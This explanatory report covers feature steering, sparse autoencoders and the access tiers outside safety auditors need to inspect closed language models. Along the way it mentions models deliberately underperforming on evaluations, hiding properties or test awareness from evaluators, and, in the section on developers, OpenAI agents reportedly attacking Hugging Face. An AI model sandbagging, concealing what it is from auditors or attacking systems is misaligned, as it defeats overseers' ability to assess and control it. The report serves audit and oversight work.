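# Access to Model Internals for Safety Audits: Who Can Steer Features and What Auditors Need

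## Features, steering and safety audits

Feature steering is a technique for changing what a language model writes by altering the intermediate numbers it computes. A researcher finds a pattern in those numbers that seems to represent a concept, such as a famous bridge or a mistake in code. The researcher then makes the pattern stronger or weaker while the model runs and compares the output with what the model writes without the change. If the output shifts in the expected direction, the pattern probably plays some part in producing that behaviour.

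Steering is useful in safety audits because ordinary test questions may never reveal some things about a model, such as whether it pursues a goal it conceals. Developers can steer their own models, but outside auditors usually can't. Most leading models run on their developers' servers, where outsiders can only send text in and get text back, and steering requires permission to change the numbers the model computes in between.

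### How text becomes activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture as a sequence of additions. The model first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020). Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another's, and they alternate with layers that process each position separately. Every layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. A final step turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. The model picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

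Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

The numbers a model computes in this way are its activations. They depend on the input text, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training. Each layer adds its output to the stream, where it stays unless a later layer removes it, so a change that a researcher makes at a middle layer reaches every layer after it.

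### Features and sparse autoencoders

Single entries in these vectors are hard to interpret. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a lay account of this research on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a neuron in an image model that was active for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual explanation is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons. Anthropic trained a toy network with 30 neurons to keep track of 400 concepts. When the concepts came up rarely enough, the network stored several of them in the same neurons. For instance, five concepts shared two neurons, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

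Researchers look for directions instead of single neurons. A direction is a fixed proportion between the entries of a vector, such as three parts of the first entry to four of the second. A feature is a direction that researchers take to stand for a concept, which can be present weakly or strongly along it. The idea that models represent concepts as directions is a working assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) relies only on the weaker claim that the structure is roughly linear in enough places for interventions to work.

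The common tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on activations recorded from the language model. The language model itself stays frozen, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) notes. An SAE has two parts with a list of numbers between them. The encoder takes an activation vector h and computes a strength for each feature i:

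fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ and bᵢ are numbers that the SAE learns. The resulting list of strengths is the sparse code: it may have millions of entries, and for any one token nearly all of them are zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up feature directions, each multiplied by its strength:

ĥ = b₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training minimizes the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a weighted sum of the feature strengths. The second term keeps the code sparse. Without it, the SAE could rebuild each vector from thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to mean anything.

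Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this at Anthropic for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. They trained three SAEs on the middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones, so the features left up to 35% unexplained. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were never active across a sample of ten million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million in use.

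An SAE produces unlabeled directions. To label one, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they share, a job they now often give to another language model. One feature in the 34-million-feature set was strongest on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also active on pictures of the bridge and on the opening sentence of its Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. Other San Francisco landmarks activated it weakly. Features together with their labels make up a feature dictionary. A label can be wrong or too broad, and even a good one describes only when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could reliably accompany a concept without having any function.

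### Steering and clamping

To find out whether a feature does anything, researchers change it. The simplest version adds a multiple of a direction to the activations:

h′ = h + αd

The vector d is the direction, and the number α sets how strongly to steer along it. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. The layers above then compute from h′ as though the layers below had produced it.

A common way to find a direction without an SAE is to run the model on two sets of prompts, one with the concept and one without, and subtract the second set's average activations from the first's. *Steering Awareness* (2025) does this with the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, compared with 152 neutral words. It adds the resulting direction about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, at the last token of the prompt.

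Clamping is a variant for people who have a feature dictionary. Here the researcher chooses what the strength of the feature should end up being. Templeton and colleagues first split the activation vector into the SAE's reconstruction and whatever the reconstruction missed. They set one feature's strength to the chosen value, leave every other feature and the missed part alone, and add the two pieces back together. Since only one term in the sum has changed, the whole procedure comes down to

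h′ = h + (c − f)d

where f is the feature's present strength and c the chosen one.

Suppose a feature has direction d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and strength f = 2, and a researcher wants to clamp it to c = 10. The clamp adds (10 − 2) × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 6.4), so an activation of (2, 1) becomes (6.8, 7.4). On a token where the feature's strength was already 9, the same clamp would add only (0.6, 0.8), while plain steering with α = 8 would add (4.8, 6.4) to both tokens. Setting c to 0 removes the feature, which for the first token means adding (−1.2, −1.6). Clamping therefore requires measuring f at every token, whereas plain steering can add the same vector without measuring it.

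Raising the bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest observed strength made the model begin describing itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another feature was active on many kinds of programming error. Raising it to three times its maximum made the model report an error in code that had none. When the code contained a misspelt variable name, setting the feature to minus five times its maximum made the model print the answer that correct code would have given. Setting an addition feature to five times its maximum made the model report that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returned 3 and explain that the function computes a sum.

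These are selected examples, and most of the strengths are far outside the range the feature reached on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues typically needed values between −10 and 10 times the observed maximum to get interesting results. Values around 100 times the maximum produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

Templeton and colleagues also tried steering seven concepts with both SAE features and directions computed by subtraction from a handful of examples. Both methods worked for two of the concepts, and only the features worked for the other five. The comparison was small and used hand-tuned strengths, and Ostermann and colleagues cite a later evaluation in which SAEs did worse at steering than simple differences of averages. For auditing, the better argument for a dictionary is probably the one Templeton and colleagues favour, that it can reveal concepts nobody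 thought to look for. An auditor who builds directions from example prompts has to guess the concept first.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and probes

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses "steering" only for changes to a model's activations while it runs. Some writers use the word for any way of guiding a model, including careful instructions, but the narrow sense is the useful one for questions of access. It distinguishes steering from prompting, which changes the input text, and from fine-tuning, which changes the weights.

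Prompting and steering aren't sharply distinct, because a prompt also changes a model's activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a kind of steering that changes activations differently at each token. But a person writing a prompt chooses only the words, not how the activations change, and anyone with an ordinary user account can do it.

Fine-tuning is further training that affects every later use of the model and is hard to undo, so an auditor who fine-tunes a model is afterwards testing a somewhat different one. Steering affects the model only while someone applies it, and the original model is unchanged afterwards.

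Probes are the method people most easily confuse with steering, because both work on activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text or the model's state from the activations, such as whether an answer is deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite work in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. A probe reads activations without changing them, so its success shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model's later layers use it. Steering along the probe's direction is one way to check.

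### What a safety audit has to establish

An audit needs a claim, evidence that bears on the claim, and a checker who is independent of whoever made it. A company's tests of its own model, even excellent ones, supply only the claim and the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. For the most capable models, it recommends that the checker be a third party with deep access to non-public information. It also calls for cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditor and developer, and for disclosure of financial ties.

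Google DeepMind claimed in a safety case that a model lacked the stealth and awareness of its own situation needed for scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while deceiving the people in charge. The company offered test results as evidence. Outside reviewers, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), judged the claim unjustified, partly because a model might deliberately underperform on such tests. Low scores would then establish a minimum for the model's abilities but give little evidence of the maximum.

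An auditor needs only one transcript of a model lying to prove that it can lie, but can't prove that it won't from any number of honest transcripts. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, observe that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. The reviewers of DeepMind's case add that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show failure rates of around one in a billion. To reach 95% confidence in that figure by testing alone, an auditor would need about three billion independent trials without a failure.

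Even that assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had it. If both models are certain to produce a clean record, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a clean record should not change anyone's opinion about whether the model has the property. Real concealment would presumably be imperfect, so test results provide some evidence, but more tests of the same kind don't fix the problem.

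Evidence from inside a model might show more convincingly than its answers can that it lacks a harmful behavior. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had revealed liberal or conservative views, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of even-handed answers. Some researchers hope for much more. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a goal called enumerative safety, in which a complete list of a model's features would guarantee that it won't do certain dangerous things.

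The unexplained third of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that existing feature dictionaries are far from complete. Finding a deception feature also proves little about whether a model deceives, because a model needs some representation of lying to follow the plot of a novel. Seth and Sankarapu think that claims of absence require internal evidence, but they also say that current methods are too immature to supply it alone. Steering can show that a push along one direction brings out a behaviour, but when a push brings out nothing, all the other directions remain untested.

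### Kinds of access, and who has them

What evidence an auditor can gather depends on what the developer lets the auditor touch. Casper and colleagues distinguish four basic kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets the auditor write inputs, submit them and study the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, for example some activations or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens.
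- White-box access covers the full system: weights, activations, gradients (which measure how a result would respond to a small change in each number) and the ability to fine-tune.
- Outside-the-box access means information about how the developer built and deploys the system, such as source code, documentation, training data and the findings of internal tests.

Outside-the-box access can accompany black-, grey- or white-box access. Grey-box access covers a wide range, which later authors have divided more finely. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for the form closest to full white-box access, in which auditors can run whatever analysis they like on the model but can't copy its weights.

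Steering depends more on whether an auditor has read or write access than on the labels. Read access lets an auditor see activations, gradients or weights, and write access lets them change activations or weights. A developer could let an auditor see every activation in a model without letting them change any. Steering requires write access only to activations, so the weights can stay on the developer's machines.

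The debate involves five groups. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the models, hold the weights and decide who else gets access. External evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, are private organisations that test models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Government institutes, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then addressed. Academics have done most of their evaluation work on models whose weights, data and methods are public. Users of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can read and steer the models' internals without the developer's permission, but may still lack the training data and the developer's internal test results.

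## What access each interpretability method needs

Black-box, grey-box and white-box access each cover many operations, and a developer can allow some of them without allowing the rest. The sections below describe each operation, roughly in order from least access to most, and what passes between the auditor and the developer's servers.

### Text, probabilities and written reasoning

The most basic form of access is sampling, where the auditor sends a prompt and gets text back. Jailbreak attempts and tests of dangerous abilities work this way. Their results depend heavily on which version of the model the auditor can sample. If a model doesn't answer a question about a pathogen, the cause may be its safety training, a filter in front of it, or a lack of knowledge. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026)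 counts several extras as black-box access, including a version of the model without harmlessness training and a switch that turns the filters off. With those, an auditor can often tell the three causes apart without seeing any internals.

Sampling is a poor way to measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who samples it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer. Token probabilities help here. If the developer returns them, the auditor can submit the prompt together with the answer and multiply:

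P(answer) = p(first token) × p(second token, given the first) × …

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 have a combined probability of one in 10,000, which the auditor can calculate from a single run. But this is the probability of one exact wording. A model could phrase the same dangerous answer in thousands of ways, so the auditor's version may be improbable even when the answer is common.

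Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Ordinary users often see only a summary, so access to the raw text is a separate permission. Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box access, although they put token probabilities in the grey-box group, so the order here is only approximate. They say raw reasoning can help an auditor tell refusal or underperformance from a real limit on ability. It can't show an influence that the model never writes down. In its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into written explanations. It found cases in which the model apparently recognised that it was being tested but did not say so, and it corroborated the findings with independent methods.

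### Reading activations

An auditor with permission to read activations sends a text, names a layer and gets back one vector for each token. For a 500-token document and a model whose vectors have 8,192 entries, that is about four million numbers. These activations are enough to train a probe or calculate a direction.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview on Astral Codex Ten, explains the simplest kind of probe using an example model with three neurons. A researcher runs the model on texts about cats and averages each neuron's activation, which gives (0.8, 0, 0.35). To score a new text, the researcher can multiply each of its activations by the matching average and add up the results. A text with activations of (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.86, so it is probably about cats, while one with (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores only 0.08.

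Read access is not enough for steering. An auditor who has downloaded an activation vector h and has a direction d can compute h + αd, but the model's remaining layers must run on the altered vector to show what the model would write. This requires either the weights of those layers or permission to send the altered vector to a server that has them.

A developer who already has a feature dictionary can run the encoder on its own server and give the auditor each token's active features, with their strengths and labels. This is narrower access than raw activations. With 300 active features per token, more than the average in Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the reply would take less than 2 KB per token at six bytes per feature, compared with 16 KB for a raw vector of 8,192 numbers. The auditor could then look for features that become active whenever the model refuses a request,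 for example. The reply would not show concepts missing from the dictionary, so the auditor should also ask for the reconstruction error on each token. A large error means the features leave out much of what the model computed.

Auditors who want a dictionary of their own need the same permission to read, but at a far larger volume.

### Changing activations

A steering request contains a prompt, a layer, the token positions to change, a direction d and a strength α. The server adds αd to the layer's activations at those positions, runs the rest of the model and returns the text. A direction with 8,192 entries takes only about 16 KB.

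The activations can stay on the server, as the weights do. If the direction comes from the developer's dictionary, the auditor can send a feature's number and the strength to clamp it to, and the server can measure the feature's current strength and add the direction in the amount needed. An auditor could steer a model this way without permission to read any raw activations, but couldn't see how strong the feature normally is and would have little idea which strengths are realistic. Most auditors will therefore want to read activations as well as change them. They will also want token probabilities from the steered run, since small effects on text are hard to see without many samples.

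Write access also permits two more experiments. In ablation, the auditor switches off part of the model, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average value. In patching, the auditor copies activations from one run into another. Suppose a model answers a question truthfully under one instruction and falsely under another. If copying one layer's activations from the truthful run into the false one makes the answer truthful, something in those activations accounts for the difference. The auditor doesn't need a direction to use patching, so it is a good way to find where in the model to look for one.

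### Gradients, fine-tuning and weights

For a gradient, the auditor sends a text and chooses a score, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The server returns a vector g, with one number for each entry of the activations. The effect of steering along any direction is then approximately

change in score ≈ α (d · g)

With g = (0.5, −0.25), d = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 2, the estimate is 2 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.2. One gradient gives an estimate for every direction, so an auditor with a million-feature dictionary can rank all the features after a single pass instead of running the model a million times. The estimates hold only for small changes, though, and much published steering uses large ones, so the auditor still needs to test the top candidates by steering the model.

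To fine-tune a model through a remote service, the auditor sends training examples and the developer's servers adjust the weights. The auditor can then query the modified model without seeing its weights. Charnock and colleagues value this access because it draws out abilities that a model doesn't display, which gives a better estimate of the most it can do. However, it is difficult to tell whether the model already had an ability or learned it from the examples. Deeper access lets the auditor specify the loss function, the formula whose value training is meant to minimise.

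An auditor with the full weights can do everything above on their own machines for as long as necessary, and can also study the weights directly. They still can't see the training data or the filters around the finished product.

| Operation | What the auditor sends | What comes back | What it permits | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A prompt | Text | Tests of behaviour, jailbreak attempts | Most rare behaviour; the cause of an answer |
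| Token probabilities | A prompt and a candidate answer | A probability for each token | Measuring a rare answer in one run | The same answer in other words |
| Raw chain of thought | A prompt | The model's full written reasoning | Telling refusal from inability | Influences the model doesn't write down |
| Reading activations | A text and a choice of layer | One vector per token | Probes; directions from contrasting prompts | Whether later layers use the information |
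| Applying a supplied dictionary | A text | Active features, strengths and labels | Searching for unexpected concepts | Concepts missing from the dictionary |
| Training a dictionary | A large body of text, and usually code | Activations in bulk, or a finished dictionary | A search independent of the developer's features | Whatever the new dictionary fails to reconstruct |
| Writing to activations | A prompt, a place, a direction and a strength | Text or probabilities from the changed run | Steering, ablation and patching | The effect of directions nobody tried |
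| Gradients | A text and a score | The score's sensitivity to each activation | Ranking many directions at once | The effect of large changes |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples | A modified model to query | Drawing out hidden abilities | Whether the original model had the behaviour |
| Full weights | Nothing after the transfer | The model's files | All of the above, and study of the weights | Training data and deployment filters |

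### Where the direction comes from

An auditor with write access still needs to know which direction to write. Guessing won't work, because in a space of 8,192 dimensions a random direction typically overlaps with any particular one by about 1/√8192, or roughly 1%. Nearly all of a random push would therefore be in directions unrelated to the concept the auditor cares about.

The developer's dictionary is the easiest source to use. The auditor needs no raw activations and can browse for concepts that nobody on the audit team had thought of. But the dictionary isn't independent of the developer, who chose the training text, the number of features and the labelling method. Any of these choices could hide something by accident. For instance, if one broad feature covers both fiction and lies, an auditor who steers with it will have trouble interpreting the result. The auditor can test a label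 by submitting new texts and checking when the feature becomes active, but this won't reveal features missing from the dictionary.

Contrasting prompts make the auditor less dependent on the developer but require a little read access. With 100 prompts that involve a concept, 100 that don't, and one vector from each prompt, the auditor downloads about 3 MB and subtracts one set's average from the other's. The resulting direction represents whatever differs between the two sets, which may not be the concept. If the prompts about deception are also longer or more dramatic, the direction will partly represent length or drama. Even a well-matched set may capture deception as a topic of conversation instead of the act of deceiving someone.

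A dictionary trained by the auditor could, in principle, allow an open-ended search that doesn't rely on the developer's choices, but the results depend on the training. According to the Astral Codex Ten overview, teams that mapped the same model found different features, and dictionaries generally failed to outperform simpler methods in practical uses such as lie detection. So if an auditor's dictionary differed from the developer's, neither would necessarily be wrong.

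For most audits, it is probably best to search the developer's dictionary and then check the interesting features with contrasting prompts. If the directions from the dictionary and the prompts overlap strongly and have similar effects on the model's output, together they are better evidence than either alone. This approach needs only a few megabytes of activations, while training a new dictionary needs several million times as much.

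### The cost of training a dictionary from outside

If a model computes 8,192 activations per token at a given layer and stores each in 2 bytes, one token produces about 16 KB of data at that layer. A billion tokens, a plausible amount of training text for a dictionary, produce about 16 TB at the same layer.

Transferring 16 TB of data from one layer takes about a day and a half over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. That is tolerable, but an auditor seldom knows in advance which layer matters. Transferring all the layers of an 80-layer model would mean moving about 1,300 TB, which takes about four months. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had roughly a week with the model.

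Computing the activations is much quicker than moving them. A model with 100 billion weights needs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or 2 × 10²⁰ operations for a billion tokens. Sixty-four chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would finish in a little over two hours.

It therefore makes more sense to run the training program on the developer's machines. The program receives activations in batches, uses each batch to improve the dictionary and then deletes the batch. A buffer of activations for a million tokens takes up 16 GB. The finished dictionary is also fairly small. With a million features, each with 8,192 numbers in the encoder and as many in the decoder, it takes up about 33 GB. The auditor can take the dictionary away or, if the developer objects, use it on the developer's machines. The drawback is that the auditor has to trust that those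 machines ran the right program on the right model.

Security is the other reason to work beside the model. At 2 bytes per weight, the hypothetical model takes up 200 GB, about one-eightieth the size of the activations from a single layer. Sending the auditor the whole model would be much easier than sending those activations, but most developers want to protect the weights. Sharing activations in bulk also carries risk. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reverse-engineer a model, and they suggest that auditors work through a remote interface or on the developer's site.

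### Two published scales of access

Charnock and colleagues group these permissions into three access levels, which they match to standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each level includes the ones below it and covers information and time as well as the model.

- AL1 consists of black-box access, including raw chains of thought, earlier checkpoints of the model and a version without harmlessness training. The auditor also gets basic facts about the training data and safeguards and has at least 20 business days.
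- AL2 adds fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, control over how the model picks tokens, token probabilities and the responses of the safety filters. The developer describes its own evaluation methods in detail. The minimum time is the same.
- AL3 adds full access to activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores that the model turns into token probabilities), fine-tuning with a custom loss function and complete internal test reports. The auditor has more than 20 business days.

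Steering first appears at AL3, because the paper defines full access to activations as the ability to view and change them. But the classification of activation access is inconsistent. The underlying taxonomy counts observing activations as grey-box access, yet AL2, which is meant to be the grey-box level, doesn't list activations among its permissions. The paper also mentions latent-space attacks, which work by altering activations, as a benefit of grey-box access, and similar interventions as a benefit of white-box access.

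Fine-tuning is also oddly placed, a level below steering even though it changes the model more lastingly. This is because AL2 reflects what developers have already provided, and some have let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model, so they put it at the experimental level. The levels partly reflect custom, and steering may rank high only because few developers have offered it. Under the paper's scheme, developers can still choose permissions individually, so a developer could add steering to AL2 without adding gradients, although the combination would have no name.

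A matrix from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, comes closer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) presents the matrix, which grew out of workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists. Google supported the project. The matrix covers six types of access and rates the security risks of each. It divides access to model internals into read and write, and lists activation modification under write.

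Steering therefore requires write access, but that term can cover changes to activations that disappear at the end of a run or lasting changes to weights. The RUSI paper defines grey-box and white-box access much as Casper and colleagues do, and neither category fits an auditor who may change activations but not see the weights. That auditor has more than grey-box access and less than white-box access. An agreement between a developer and an auditor on "grey-box access" or "AL2" doesn't establish whether the auditor can steer.

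### Can auditors do without a trained dictionary?

Researchers do much of the work of finding directions because they believe individual neurons are unreadable. Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

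As part of his case, Cammarata reinterprets old examples. A neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars was long the standard evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but he now thinks it detects a V-shaped outline. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. In language models, he finds that neurons tend to expand from one meaning to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

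If he is right, a model comes with something like a dictionary built in. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describe a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. For neurons with activations a₁, a₂ and so on, the layer's total contribution is

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

This has the same form as the sum in a sparse autoencoder's decoder, except that the model learned the vectors w during its own training. Raising a neuron's activation by α adds αw, which steers the model along w. Shone and Dunlap found that these vectors steered the behaviour of open-weight models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers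 trained on labelled examples.

Goodfire followed the essay with more systematic tests on another open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each pass, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so they also ran a harder test, simulating each neuron's activity token by token from its description. When a neuron was strongly active, replacing its real values with the simulated ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching it off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

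Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata found one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons from GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. Better tools probably explain some of it, and a more generous standard may explain some too. The percentages depend a good deal on what counts as one meaning. Cammarata says his figure changes with how many weak activations he includes and whether he treats closely related idioms in two languages as one thing.

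Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's standard is too loose and, according to IBTimes UK, doesn't think it significantly changes the field's general picture. His more serious worry for auditing, as the Hindustan Times reports it, is that descriptions of single neurons may be incomplete. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a harmful plan when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and a correct description of each neuron alone wouldn't reveal that. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) partly addresses this worry by reporting that, in the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But it also reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changes to many neurons, so a list of single neurons doesn't yet explain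 how they work together.

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. The money at stake is a reason to want replications from groups with no stake in Goodfire. The Anthropic fellows' results are a start, although the fellows tested different claims.

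If a model's neurons were readable, an auditor would not need to train a dictionary or deal with the problem that two trained dictionaries may disagree. Someone would still have to run large amounts of text through the model to label the neurons, but this is less work than training a dictionary because the program can keep only the few passages that activate each neuron most strongly.

The access requirements would barely change. To label neurons, an auditor has to read their activations. Each vector w is a column of the model's weights, so the developer must either reveal it or let the auditor choose a neuron for the server to steer. To check a label, the auditor has to change the neuron's activation and see what happens. Tigges and colleagues could run their tests because anyone can download the Qwen models. An outside auditor of a closed model would need the developer's permission for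 each test.

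## Who can read and steer which models today

Nearly everyone who can steer a model has its weights. Developers can steer the models they train, and anyone can steer a model whose weights are free to download. Outside evaluators of closed models usually get text and some background information. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's, but the terms published since mostly cover documents, test results and conversations with staff.

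### Developers and their own models

A developer can carry out every operation in the previous section on any model it has trained, released or not. Anthropic had feature dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and its staff read activations when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. For about a day in May 2024, the company let the public chat with a version of Claude whose Golden Gate Bridge feature it had turned up, but users couldn't choose another feature or change the strength.

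A developer with full access to its models' weights and activations may still look for outside help in interpreting them. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with the interpretability startup Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff tried to work out how the company's AI had caused security breaches. In one breach, OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

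### Open-weight models

Anyone with the hardware can read and steer an open-weight model without asking permission. At 2 bytes per parameter, a model with 9 billion parameters takes up 18 GB, which fits on one high-end gaming graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 GB, which fills 25 data-centre chips with 80 GB each. A company can afford that, though most hobbyists can't. The notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview with Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire, describe steering a model of that size in real time. In February 2026 Goodfire also published a post on collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model. So size alone doesn't explain why outsiders can't steer the leading closed models.

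Several groups have published SAEs, so users don't have to train their own. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, from 2024, covers every layer of two open-weight Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and some layers of a larger one. Llama Scope, from a team led by researchers at Fudan University, contains 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire published SAEs for one layer each of that model and Llama 3.3 70B.

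An auditor can't use these dictionaries on a closed model. A direction in Gemma is a list of numbers in Gemma's coordinates, and the same numbers would mean nothing in a GPT model. At most, auditors can use work on open models to get ideas about which concepts to look for and which methods to try.

Open weights also leave out much of what an auditor might want, such as the training data. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes the training data for its Olmo models too. In September 2026 Ai2 described how Goodfire had used its data, training recipes and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) to predict how training would change a model's behaviour. Goodfire also traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested fixes. A series of checkpoints shows when a behaviour first appeared. Someone with only the finished weights could steer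 the model but couldn't trace a behaviour to training examples in this way.

### Hosted research tools

Some services run open-weight models for people without the hardware. On the website Neuronpedia, visitors can browse features from public dictionaries, look at the texts that activate them, and steer some of the models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation, runs large models on its servers. Researchers send it short programs that read or change the models' activations. Goodfire launched a commercial platform, Ember, in December 2024. According to the Longterm Wiki, Ember let users examine individual features and edit a model's behaviour without retraining, and it supported models such as Llama 3.3 70B.

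These are all steerable endpoints, meaning remote interfaces that let users steer a model without giving them its weights. They show that an outsider can steer a model on someone else's machines. But the models they offer already have public weights, so the hosts have little to protect. Hosts also change which models they offer and can close a service. An auditor who relies on a steerable endpoint should save the exact model version and the steering directions used, so that others can repeat the experiment on downloaded weights.

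### What outside evaluators ordinarily receive

Evaluators of closed models depend on the access developers agree to provide. In a survey response published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 received early checkpoints and release candidates. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a similar arrangement from February 2026, when Apollo tested a near-final checkpoint of GPT-5.3-Codex for deception and sabotage. For Claude Opus 4.6, released the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex, it records only that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. An evaluator with a voluntary agreement can decline in this way, but it can't demand the extra access that might let it reach a conclusion.

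For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published a clear list of what it received in June 2026:

- the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer safeguards, through an API (an interface for programs);
- the model's raw chain of thought, also through an API;
- a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex software for third-party assessors;
- updated answers to a questionnaire METR had written for an earlier risk assessment.

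METR could therefore sample the model and read its reasoning, but nothing on the list let it read activations, so it couldn't have trained a probe, let alone steered the model. Charnock and colleagues would class nearly all of this access as AL1, the lowest of their three levels.

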